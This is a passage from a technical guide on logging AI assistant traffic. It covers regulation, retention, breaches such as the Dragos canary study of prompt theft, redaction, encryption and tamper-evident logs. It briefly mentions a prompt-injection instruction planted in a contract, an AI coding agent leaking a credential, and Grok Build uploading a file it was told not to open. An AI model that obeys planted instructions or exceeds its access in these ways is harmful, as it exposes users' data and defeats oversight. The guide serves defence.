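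The draft reflects OWASP's thinking in March and isn't a reliable guide to what version 1.0 requires. The section had eight items in March, but when Komenda added three more in June, their numbers started at seven, so OWASP had removed, merged or moved at least two by then. Anyone who writes the content rule into a contract should copy the wording from chapter 12 of version 1.0. The March wording was also flawed because it asked for both consent and a legal basis, which seemed to prevent a bank from keeping conversations without consent even when the law required it to keep them. European data protection law treats consent as only one of six possible legal bases.

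Logging content only after a security event depends heavily on the filters. If no filter recognises an attack, the log holds only metadata for what is probably the attack an investigator most wants to read. The March draft also had a level 3 requirement to detect attacks spread over several turns, none of which looks malicious alone. If a filter first reacts to the sixth message and logging starts there, the log will not contain the first five.

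To reduce this problem, the gateway can hold each conversation in a temporary store for, say, 24 hours, then copy the whole conversation to the log if any turn raises an alarm and delete it otherwise. The company can also keep old versions of its documents and system prompts. The sample record lists version 3 of the contract, so an investigator can open that version and find the planted instruction without a stored copy of the conversation. The user's own words are still lost if nobody notices the attack within a day.

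For most internal assistants and customer chatbots, the company should log metadata for every request, the arguments that determine what each tool call does, and full content only for conversations that raise an alarm. Logging full content more widely is easier to justify where the law requires it, or during a short trial whose users have agreed to it. The company should redact logs before storing them and let few people read them.

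### What NIST and EU law require

Four controls in SP 800-53 deal with these choices, and all four are in the low, moderate and high baselines. Under AU-02 the organisation chooses which types of event to log, explains why they are enough for an investigation, and reviews the list from time to time. AU-03 requires each record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. In the sample these are the event, time, component, source address, outcome and user fields. AU-12 requires named parts of the system to produce the records, so an operator who names only the gateway will have no record of what the retrieval database returned. AU-11 covers retention but lets the organisation set the period. An enhancement, AU-03(03), limits the personal information in audit records to what a privacy assessment has identified, which again favours metadata.

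The EU AI Act sets a minimum period for keeping logs, but only for high-risk systems. That category would normally include a tool that ranks job applicants but not the clerk's assistant. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. VDE's *EU AI Act*, a guide from the German electrical engineering association, lists three purposes for these logs: detecting risks and significant modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on sale, and supervising its operation.

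Article 12 specifies log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input data that produced a match, and who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, the article doesn't specify whether the log must include content. A metadata log may well be enough if it can serve the three purposes.

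Article 19 covers providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, and Article 26(6) covers deployers, the organisations that use it. Providers and deployers must both keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Six months could be too short for a hiring tool if rejected applicants can bring a claim later than that. An employer whose supplier hosts the tool should settle in the contract who keeps the logs and how the employer can get them, because the supplier may delete them while the employer still needs them.

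These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed dates replaced an earlier plan to link the start to the Commission's judgment that the rules were ready to apply.

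According to the compliance company Modulos, a high-risk system on sale before the new dates is exempt from the obligations until its design changes significantly, but one used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A company may not be able to rely on this exemption for long, since replacing the underlying model could count as a significant change.

Two standards are meant to supply the detail that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is a European one on logging, transparency and human oversight. The "pr" marks a draft, and Zhao and colleagues, whose chapter cites drafts from September 2026, describe guidance on logging as still in preparation. Once the Commission lists a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of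 the Act. An international standard has that effect only if the European bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it. Until a standard is listed, a company can use it as a checklist, but following it won't prove compliance.

### Storage for a million requests a day

The totals below assume a service that handles a million requests a day, each similar to the clerk's and producing six records. The sample record takes about 950 bytes with its hashes written out in full, so 1 kB per record is a reasonable estimate. Each request's three model calls process about 7,000 tokens in total, or 28 kB of text at four bytes per token. The totals also assume 183 days of logs, no compression and a single copy.

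| What the company keeps | Added per day | Total after six months |
|---|---|---|
| One metadata record per request | 1 GB | 0.18 TB |
| All six metadata records | 6 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Six records, plus content for one flagged request in 200 | 6.1 GB | 1.1 TB |
| Six records, plus all content, deleted after 30 days | 34 GB | 1.9 TB |
| Six records, plus all content for six months | 34 GB | 6.2 TB |

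At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, the fullest log would cost about $155 a month to store and the six metadata records about $27. Backups and search indexes could make both figures several times higher, but the difference would still be small compared with the cost of the processors. For an assistant of this size, privacy and the risk of theft are much better reasons than cost to leave content out of the log.

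Cost matters more when prompts are long. If the three calls each included a 100,000-token code base, their content would take 1.2 MB per request and about 220 TB over six months, or $5,500 a month at the same price. Logs can also grow unexpectedly in long conversations, because chatbots usually send the whole history to the model with each new message. In a ten-turn conversation that adds 500 tokens per turn, a log of every call's full input and output stores 27,500 tokens, 5.5 times the length of the conversation. Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids the repetition. One contributor to Drupal, a program for running websites, proposed turning off content logging by default because of log size (murz, in *Disable logging raw AI input and output by default*).

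### Choosing the period

The 68 days between the Ollama fix and the public record of the flaw are a useful lower limit for log retention. When the record appeared, a company with 30 days of logs could have checked less than half of that time, and one with 90 days could have checked little of the period before the fix. According to Secure Code Warrior's *Insufficient logging and monitoring*, the card industry's standard requires three months of logs that staff can search almost at once and twelve months that they can restore on request.

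The same split would work for AI metadata. A full year of the six records takes up 2.2 TB, so storage cost is no obstacle, and a year is longer than the EU minimum. Because the metadata includes user identities, the company should be able to explain why it needs them for a year. It can delete content from flagged conversations much sooner, for instance 90 days after the case closes. Automatic deletion must skip records needed for an open investigation or a court case.

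The retention period has to apply to every place that holds the data. A model server left in debugging mode may write whole prompts to a file that nobody has listed, and a monitoring supplier may keep its own copy longer than the company does. *V16* requires a written inventory of what each layer of an application logs, where the logs go, who can read them and how long they are kept. The inventory for the clerk's assistant should have separate lines for the gateway, the model server, the retrieval database, the tools, the monitoring service and the backups.

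## Keeping prompts and logs confidential

A stranger might be able to read users' conversations in any of the places listed in that inventory. In January 2025 Wiz found a log database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat messages in plain text and secret keys, and visitors could change the data as well as read it. DeepSeek closed the database within an hour of hearing from Wiz, but Wiz thought others had probably already found it because it was so easy to find.

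Vyro AI, which makes the image app ImagineArt and two chatbots, made the same mistake. According to Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data*, in April 2025 an open database was leaking 116 GB of live logs that included users' prompts and bearer tokens. A bearer token gives account access to whoever holds it, so anyone who read the logs could have taken over accounts and opened their full chat histories. The database held only two to seven days of logs at a time, but search engines for internet-connected devices had listed the server since mid-February, so anyone who returned every two days could have collected about nine weeks of prompts.

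An intruder can also reach logs through the model server. In November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in SGLang, an open-source model server, to run code on one of NEAR AI's machines. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker took account details of about 100 users and accessed 18 agents on an older system, including their chat histories and logs. Two cloud customers' API keys were in logs. The attacker could also have read requests as the server processed them, even those in the "confidential" mode. That mode uses hardware to hide a program's memory from the machine's owner, but it gave no protection here because the attacker's code ran inside the hidden area. A model server doesn't need to read old logs, and the customers' keys should not have been logged.

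### Telemetry held by a supplier

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used its API website. In November 2025 an intruder exported some of that data from Mixpanel. *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* (Shrivastava, 2025) lists the exported data as account names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user or organisation identifiers. According to OpenAI, the intruder got no prompts, passwords or API keys. Mixpanel told OpenAI about the intrusion on 9 November and gave it the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel in its live services and warned customers about phishing.

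The stolen data was all metadata, but a list of people who hold API accounts is useful for phishing. Measuring visits to a website rarely requires names or email addresses. If the website had sent Mixpanel a random identifier for each account, and OpenAI had kept the matching list, the thief would have had locations and browsers but no names or email addresses. A company should also know which fields it sends to each supplier, so that it can tell customers what is at risk without waiting 16 days for a copy of the stolen data.

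### The Dragos study

A prompt may pass through several companies, each of which can read all of it. An AI router such as OpenRouter gives a customer one key and one bill for hundreds of models, and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. Some requests also go through marketplaces where resellers compete on price.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, tested what happens to prompts along these routes. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), published on 19 November, reports breaches at three providers, theft of prompts and ignored privacy settings. From July to November, the team sent nearly two million prompts containing canary credentials, which are fake keys or links planted so that any use of them reveals a leak. Each prompt carried a one-time web address, a fake login and a real but empty key to Amazon's cloud service,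 AWS, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. Every secret went out in only one request, so a single use could identify the prompt, the model and the route.

The team also tried to map the routes, using error messages passed back from one company to the next and the addresses of machines that fetched images. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports about 2,000 routes, several hundred of which ran through a system that nobody could identify. Dragos also found a router passing requests to a marketplace without telling its customers, and a seller that padded each prompt with roughly 1,000 tokens the customer never saw.

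The most serious finding was theft at hosting providers, the companies whose machines run the models. At least three showed signs of compromise, and none knew until Dragos told them. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 AWS keys in the second half of October. They tried some within hours and made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services in all. They searched file storage and the services where companies keep passwords, and tried to switch on Amazon's AI models, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*. They also added new users, which can preserve access after the owner cancels the stolen key. Some of the stolen secrets came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Moore concludes that someone was copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. Operators therefore have reason to guard the gateway as closely as the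 model server.

Some of the leaks happened without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that several resellers on a marketplace could view and keep customers' prompts using the marketplace's standard logging functions. Moore found that some resellers passed data to people who later used the planted credentials.

The study also tested zero data retention, a provider's promise not to keep prompts or responses after answering. From July to October, systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection. The higher share may only reflect the routes those prompts took, but the setting did not stop prompts from being collected.

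### What the canaries can attribute

A used canary proves that someone obtained the text of a prompt, but not which company leaked it, because several may have handled that prompt. Dragos narrowed the possibilities by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to use of the canary. It applied the same reasoning to the Chinese laboratory, which Moore later identified to Reuters as MiniMax. The links came under scrutiny only when requests reached MiniMax's own cloud, not when other companies ran its models, according to The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says*.

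Some canaries give stronger evidence than others. An opened link may have an innocent cause, because security software opens links to check whether they are dangerous, but link checkers do not add users to a stranger's cloud account. The network address behind a visit identifies a connection, not a person. The researchers saw unusual activity from the Moscow region, for example, but could not establish that anyone had opened the links from Russia.

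The study gives only a minimum estimate of theft, because a thief who copies prompts and never tries the keys leaves no trace. A route with no alarms is therefore not proven safe. Customers also cannot use the study to calculate their risk per prompt. The 200 keys amount to one in 10,000 prompts, but the prompts were spread over some 2,000 routes, and the rate of theft on the worst routes was presumably far higher. Dragos thinks real customers' prompts were almost certainly copied along with the bait. That inference is sound for the compromised providers, whose machines handled both, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

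### What the companies replied

MiniMax said that its security system had collected and stored web links from messages that arrived through other providers, and had automatically opened some to check for threats. It said it had not kept full conversations, had deleted the stored links and had stopped the practice. Dragos most often saw an internet connection in Singapore open links two or three days after the request, which fits this account. By this account, MiniMax also kept part of prompts whose senders had asked it to keep nothing.

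The explanation doesn't cover everything. One link turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a workplace messaging service, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* puts the first visit from China at 24 days after sending. An employee looking into an alert could have pasted the link there, but MiniMax's statement did not mention the incident. Dragos also saw attempts to download private code named in the prompts after the link-opening seemed to end on 22 October. The statement did not address these attempts either, and it is unclear who made them.

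OpenRouter said that nobody had breached its own systems. It removed three providers, withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution, and adopted Dragos's method for its own checks. Accounts differ on who the three were. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named them. All three companies have published explanations of their own:

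| Company | What it says happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of prompts | Samples from June and July 2026 |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled requests for a DeepSeek model and took credentials from it | 21–22 October, possibly until 8 November |
| Novita | A routing mistake sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax itself | 28 May to 11 November |

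Phala's dates match the theft of the 200 keys, but Dragos has not confirmed the link. Novita describes a mistake, not an intrusion, so the three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. Together AI's case most resembles DeepSeek's, because the thief took prompts that Together AI had chosen to store.

Atlas Cloud, a US company that resold access to MiniMax's models, had chosen MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to keep its customers' data from being processed in China. It stopped forwarding requests and told customers to treat any secrets they had sent to the affected models as exposed.

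### What zero retention covers

A provider that promises not to store prompts still holds each one while answering it. Business Standard's *AI firms sharpen privacy pitch as enterprises demand control over data* reports that data can also sit in temporary logs, caches, and records for debugging or abuse monitoring. A provider that promises only not to train on customers' data can still store every prompt for a month.

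Customers can easily confuse opting out of training with opting out of storage. In July 2026 a researcher known as cereblab tested Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, with a marker file that it was told not to open. The Hacker News' *Grok Build Uploaded Entire Git Repositories to xAI Storage* (2026) reports that the program uploaded the whole repository, including its history and the marker file. In a test on a 12 GB repository, the model's own traffic came to about 192 KB, while the uploads came to 5.10 GiB. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it controlled only training. The captures showed that xAI stored the code, but did not show that anyone read it or trained on it. The uploads stopped on 13 July with no new version of the program, which means that xAI had changed a setting on its servers. A supplier can reverse such a change remotely, so a test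 that finds no uploads doesn't rule out later ones.

Keeping logs can also help security. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days of log retention for its most capable models. Business Today's *Zero retention vs data logs* reports that the company called this essential for catching attacks spread over many requests and said it expected customers to dislike it. Some customers objected. Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reports that Palantir pressed for an irrevocable zero-retention guarantee and that Nvidia kept Anthropic's models away from its more sensitive work.

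In August, OpenAI proposed another arrangement, in which its automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests and send OpenAI staff only a short signal about the kind of activity, never the text. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* says the customer could keep the data itself or store it at OpenAI, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. A thief without the keys couldn't read a stolen copy, but a system that scans the text must still have it in readable form at some point. OpenAI expects customers to investigate its alerts from their own records, so a company that buys zero retention and keeps no log of its own would have no records to check.

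### Choosing suppliers and routes

In Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". A contract should therefore name every company that may handle the prompts and require the same terms from each. In *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, advises banks to insist that a model supplier keeps no logs, session data or core dumps unless both sides agree in writing. A core dump is a copy of a program's memory saved when it crashes, and on a model server it can contain prompts. The NIST control for such suppliers, SA-09 (external system services), is in all three SP 800-53 baselines. It calls for the customer to monitor compliance as well as set terms.

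Novita's mistake lasted more than five months, and no contract would have revealed it. As a technical safeguard, customers of a router can usually choose which providers it may use, instead of accepting the default pool, and can turn off fallback to others. For sensitive work, a direct contract with the company that runs the model is simpler but costs more. Self-hosting removes the chain of outside companies altogether.

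### Removing secrets before writing

Redaction means deleting or replacing sensitive text. The gateway should redact each record in memory, before sending it to disk or a queue. If a nightly job cleans the log store instead, the original text will by then have reached the backups and the monitoring supplier. Authentication headers, which carry tokens like those Vyro AI leaked, should never enter a log. The same filter can remove secrets from prompts before they go to an outside model, which would have kept secrets out of many of the prompts that thieves collected.

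Filters work best on text with a fixed format, such as an AWS key. The application security company Apiiro found secrets that appeared to be live in 1,122 public copies of a settings file from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of these files (50%) and TruffleHog flagged 643 (57%), according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. Together they flagged 81% of the files and missed 215. The true miss rate may be higher, since Apiiro could count only the secrets it had found. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* explains that scanners miss secrets such as a password typed into a database command because nothing in the text marks it as secret.

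Secrets are probably harder to remove from chat logs than from settings files, because a user may write "the password is the dog's name plus 2019" or paste a screenshot. Personal data is even harder to remove. A pattern can find an email address or a card number, but "my sister, the only dentist in the village" identifies someone without following any format. A language model can catch some of these cases, but it is slower, misses others, and is another program that has access to every prompt. Redaction is therefore incomplete, so redacted logs still need the same protection as unredacted ones.

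Redaction also removes evidence. In the clerk's case, if a filter replaced every address with the word EMAIL, an investigator could see that something was sent, but not whether other messages went to the same recipient. If a leaked key is redacted, the company can't tell which key to replace. Replacing each value with a keyed hash, as the sample record does with the prompt, avoids much of this loss, because the investigator can still link events that share an address. For API keys, the log can store the key's public identifier. Filters also remove harmless text, especially in code, where a file's fingerprint looks much like a secret.

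### Encryption and separate rights

Disk encryption protects a log against someone who steals the disk. It would not have helped DeepSeek, because a running database decrypts its files for anyone whose query it accepts. To protect the log's content from these queries, the gateway has to encrypt it before the database receives it.

One method uses a public key that can only encrypt and a private key that decrypts. For each conversation, the gateway generates a new random key, encrypts the text with it, encrypts that key with the public key, and then deletes the unencrypted copy. The private key stays in a separate service that only the investigation tool may call. An intruder on the gateway can read requests as they pass through, as at NEAR AI, but can't decrypt older entries. Metadata can stay searchable, but nobody can search the content without decrypting it first, and losing the private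 key means losing all the content.

Encryption achieves little if one administrator account holds both the files and the key. A sensible division of rights for the clerk's assistant would be:

| Who | Write | Read | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and other services | New entries only | Nothing | Nothing |
| Engineer on call | Nothing | Metadata | Nothing |
| Investigator | Nothing | Content of named conversations, once a second person approves | Nothing |
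| Storage administrator | Nothing | Encrypted files | Only with a second person's approval |
| Key administrator | Nothing | Nothing | Can destroy keys, with a second person's approval |
| Deletion job | Nothing | Dates only | Entries past their date |

SP 800-53 covers this in AC-05, separation of duties, and AU-09(04), which restricts the management of logging to a subset of administrators. Both apply from the moderate baseline up. A five-person company can't give six roles to six different people, but it can keep the gateway from reading old logs and give the private key to someone who doesn't run the storage.

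The system should record every read of the log and the reason for it, such as a case number, in a store that the reader can't change. Many dashboards query the log database through one shared account, so the dashboard has to pass on each user's identity. Otherwise, the record shows only "dashboard" for every search. Someone should review unusual reads, such as an export of thousands of conversations or a search for a colleague's name.

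### Making deletion work

Encryption makes it easier to delete every copy of a log on time. If each day's content can be decrypted only with that day's private key, destroying the key makes the content unreadable in every backup at once. This doesn't work for copies that someone has decrypted and exported, or for a supplier's copies, so the supplier's contract should set a deletion date and the company should ask for confirmation that the copies were deleted.

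A court can order a company to keep logs that it would otherwise delete, as a US court did to OpenAI in 2025 in *The New York Times*' copyright case. Torek (2025), in *For Survivors Using Chatbots, 'Delete' Doesn't Always Mean Deleted*, points out that the order covered chats that users had deleted themselves and chats in a temporary mode, and worries about people who had asked a chatbot about domestic violence. A company therefore can't promise users that deletion will always happen on schedule, but it can log less, which leaves less for thieves to steal or courts to order preserved.

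### Canaries in one's own logs

An operator can use Dragos's method in its own logs. Operators usually use an AWS key with no permissions, in an account that holds nothing else, and set an alarm for any use of the key. The security company Thinkst offers such tokens free, according to Under30CEO. The operator puts a key into a few invented log entries that look like ordinary conversations, using different keys for the copies in the main store, the backups and the data sent to the monitoring supplier. If someone uses the key in the supplier's copy, the alarm points to the supplier, whereas a shared key would show only that some copy had leaked.

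The redaction filter will remove the canary unless the operator inserts it after the filter has run. People who read the logs should not have access to the list of canaries, since a dishonest employee who knows the fake keys can avoid them. Keys make better canaries than links because chat programs and mail scanners open links automatically, and after a few false alarms a team learns to ignore the real one. The fake conversations that contain the canaries also need a private marker so that they don't distort usage statistics or confuse an investigation.

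A team can test its suppliers the same way, by sending a unique fake key through each route it uses, with the privacy settings it relies on, and repeating the test every month. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to canaries hidden inside documents, because organisations see little of what happens to a document once an AI service has its text.

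SP 800-53 includes the technique as SI-20, tainting, but NIST puts it in none of its three baselines, so a federal agency uses canaries only if it chooses to. They cost almost nothing, and in the Dragos study they exposed breaches that three hosting companies had missed in their own systems. They do not catch someone who steals a log to read about a company's customers, because that thief has no reason to try the keys in it.

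## Making logs tamper-evident and checking that they are complete

Visitors to DeepSeek's open database could change log entries as well as read them, so the entries were no longer reliable evidence of who had accessed the database. An outside intruder may alter an AI system's log to hide a break-in, an administrator with edit rights to the log store may do so to hide a mistake, and the operator (the company that runs the system) may do so to win a dispute with a customer. The logged software may also write a false or incomplete record, usually because of a bug.

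Most of the defences make a log tamper-evident, which lets anyone who checks it later see that something changed but doesn't prevent the change. Tracing tools for AI rarely include these defences. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reviewed the documentation of eleven such tools in June 2026 and found none that protected stored records cryptographically. Its author was building an alternative, but anyone can check the finding against the same documents.

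### Storage that refuses changes

The gateway should be allowed only to add log entries, and it should send each one to another machine immediately so that an intruder on the gateway can't edit past entries. Write-once storage can also prevent administrators from changing them. Amazon's Object Lock, for example, keeps a stored file unchanged until a set date, and in its stricter mode nobody in the customer's account can lift the lock early.

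A strict lock also preserves mistakes. If a customer's medical details get into a locked log, the company has to keep them until the lock expires. It can avoid this by locking only the metadata and a fingerprint of the encrypted content. The content stays in ordinary storage, where the company can delete it or destroy its key without changing the locked part. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a similar split in its log for AI agents. It also encrypts each event under its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand gets three keys and can't read the rest.

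Write-once storage does little to assure an outsider that logs are unaltered, because the outsider must trust the company's claim that the write lock was on and that nobody changed the entries before they were stored.

### The hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it:

pᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, eᵢ is the whole of entry i, and pᵢ is the previous entry's fingerprint, which is stored in entry i. The first entry stores zeros instead. Each fingerprint therefore depends on all the entries before it. The fingerprints in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

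| Entry | Stored fingerprint of the previous entry | Content | Its own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0000 | 09:14 clerk asks for contract 8841 | 3fa9 |
| 2 | 3fa9 | 09:15 assistant emails contract to an outside address | 7be2 |
| 3 | 7be2 | 09:16 clerk logs out | 51fa |

The log contains the second and third columns, and a checker calculates the last one. Suppose an intruder edits entry 2 to show the customer's address. The entry's fingerprint becomes c40d, but entry 3 still contains the original fingerprint, 7be2, so the check fails.

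A more careful intruder also writes c40d into entry 3. That changes the fingerprint of entry 3 from 51fa to e816, but no later entry contains the old value, so the altered log passes the check. Only someone who had noted 51fa beforehand would see the change. The log also passes if the intruder deletes entry 3, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) point out in *BioFirewall*, a paper on a screening tool for genome-editing plans. The checker therefore needs the latest fingerprint and the number of entries from a source that the intruder can't change.

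### Keys that change after every entry

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash, like the one that the sample log record stores for the prompt. If the gateway used one fixed key, an intruder who took over the gateway could find it in memory and recalculate the whole chain. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey proposed a log whose key changes with every entry:

tagⱼ = MAC(Kⱼ, eⱼ) and Kⱼ₊₁ = H(Kⱼ)

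Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) explain in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* that the logger erases each key after use. The hash function can't be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in at entry 500 can calculate all later keys but no earlier ones. This property is called forward security. The intruder can write false entries from then on, but can't alter the first 499 without detection. Deleting entries 400 to 499 would leave a gap that the intruder can't fill without K₄₀₀.

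Someone else has to hold the starting key to check the log. That person can calculate every key and forge any entry, so the method protects against intruders but not against an operator who holds the starting key. Yağız and colleagues also object that checking an entry means deriving all the keys before it. An ordinary processor can derive a million keys in about a second, so the ability to forge is the more serious drawback. Digital signatures prevent the person checking the log from forging entries, because the public key used for checking cannot create signatures.

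### Merkle trees

A chain is an awkward way to prove to an outsider that a log contains a particular entry. If the outsider has only the latest fingerprint of a million-entry log, proving that entry 500,000 belongs to it requires sending them every later entry, or about 500 MB at 1 kB each. This would also show them other customers' records.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems. For a log with four entries, the logger computes their fingerprints A, B, C and D, hashes these in pairs to get AB and CD, and hashes those two together to get a single value, the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry together with D and AB. The checker computes C from the entry, CD from C and D, and the root from AB and CD, and compares the result with the known root.

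A proof needs one 32-byte fingerprint for each level of the tree, and each added level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Twenty levels cover 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The service with six million records a day needs 23, or 736 bytes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured 448 bytes at 10,000 entries, which matches the expected 14 fingerprints. Yağız and colleagues also needed 14, but their proofs averaged 1,006 bytes, presumably because of their storage format.

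Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach showed in 2009 that such trees make efficient tamper-evident logs. The public certificate logs that Intruder searched for host names use these trees, under a specification now numbered RFC 9162. These logs also provide consistency proofs, which use a similarly small number of fingerprints to show that today's log begins with yesterday's log, unchanged.

When a log has an odd number of entries, some implementations duplicate the last fingerprint to make a pair. A log of three entries then has the same root as a log of four entries in which the fourth repeats the third, so the logger should sign the number of entries together with the root.

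### An anchor outside the operator's control

An intruder who controls the machine can rebuild a tree as easily as a chain. An external anchor prevents this by lodging the root with a party that the log's operator doesn't control. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches called epochs and link each batch's Merkle root Mₜ to the value before it:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ∥ Rₜ₋₁)

The symbol ∥ means joining two values end to end. Only the 32-byte value Rₜ goes to the anchor. If someone removes a whole batch, the next value no longer matches.

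To see what each layer adds, they attacked a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The table gives the number of attacks detected.

| Attack | Chain only | Chain and Merkle tree | With external anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Delete an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Reorder events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
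| Fork the log | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The chain did not detect changes to the final event because there was no later event to check it against. The tree detected them because the logger had already stored every event's fingerprint when it closed the batch. A fork is a second version of the log that the operator shows to a different person. Each version is valid by itself, so a fork can be detected only by comparison with the anchored value.

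These scores apply only to an unskilled attacker. The simulated attacker must have left later fingerprints unchanged, because a recalculated chain would have passed every check. The tree's perfect score has the same limitation if the attacker controls the disk that holds its stored fingerprints. An operator who expects a skilled attacker therefore needs the anchor to detect edits and deletions as well as forks.

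Anchors differ in whom the checker has to trust:

| Anchor | Whom the checker trusts | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed digest files | The holder of the signing key | The holder can sign a second version |
| Timestamping service | The service's clock and key | It will stamp two versions of the same log |
| Public transparency log | The log's operator | Someone has to watch for conflicting entries |
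| Public blockchain | The chain's continued operation | Fees, and nobody may notice a late anchor |
| Customer or auditor who files the roots | That person | They may lose them |

Amazon's CloudTrail records calls to Amazon's cloud services and uses signed digest files. Seyedkazemi Ardebili notes that these files protect the record of service calls, not the text of prompts and responses. They are also of little use in a dispute with Amazon.

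Bindschaedler and colleagues built the blockchain option, but recommend it only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed on a neutral third party in advance. They didn't test the alternatives. For most companies, a daily or hourly message to an outside auditor is simpler and serves the same purpose. An intruder can still rewrite everything since the last anchor. With an anchor every minute, the service with six million records a day has up to about 4,200 exposed at any time.

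Cost depends on the number of anchors, not the number of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that 1,000 anchors would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. At those prices, anchoring once a minute would cost nearly $10,000 a day on Ethereum and about $3.30 a day on the cheaper network.

### Records that survive a crash

A crash can destroy a record before it reaches the disk. Operating systems normally report a write as finished while the data is still in memory, and copy it to disk a little later. A program can wait for the data to reach the disk, but this takes time.

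Beshane (2026) measured the delay in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* using RuntimeGuard-AI V2, a prototype that checks each AI request against a policy, logs the decision and returns a signed receipt. On one Apple computer with four worker threads, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second when it left records in memory, but only about 240 when it forced each record to disk before answering. Forcing records to disk raised the median wait from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds.

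The prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Each write to disk takes about 4 milliseconds, which allows roughly 240 records a second. Extra threads only lengthen the queue. With one, four and eight threads, throughput stayed near 243 records a second while the median wait grew from 4 to 16 to 32 milliseconds.

Six million records a day is 69 a second on average, so a system like this would keep up until traffic reached about three and a half times the average. Writing ten records to disk at a time would allow up to about 2,400 a second, although Beshane didn't test this. The system could also wait for the disk only before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Server drives with protection against power loss are often much faster, and Beshane doesn't claim that the figures apply to other hardware.

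The receipt shows whether the record was on disk when the answer was sent. A caller who keeps the receipt can later demand the matching record, so someone outside the company can detect a deletion. Beshane rebuilt the system because the code in its first published version didn't reproduce the claimed performance. A buyer should ask any supplier of audit logs whether the product sends its answer before or after the record reaches the disk.

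The operator also has to decide what happens when logging fails. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 stops accepting requests, while SP 800-53 leaves the choice to the organisation under AU-05 (response to audit logging process failures). Stopping makes sense for an assistant that can move money, but for a public chatbot it would let anyone who can fill the log disk shut down the service.

### A valid log can still be incomplete

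Every method so far protects entries after the logger writes them. Log integrity means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered recorded entries without detection, and completeness means that the logger recorded every relevant event.

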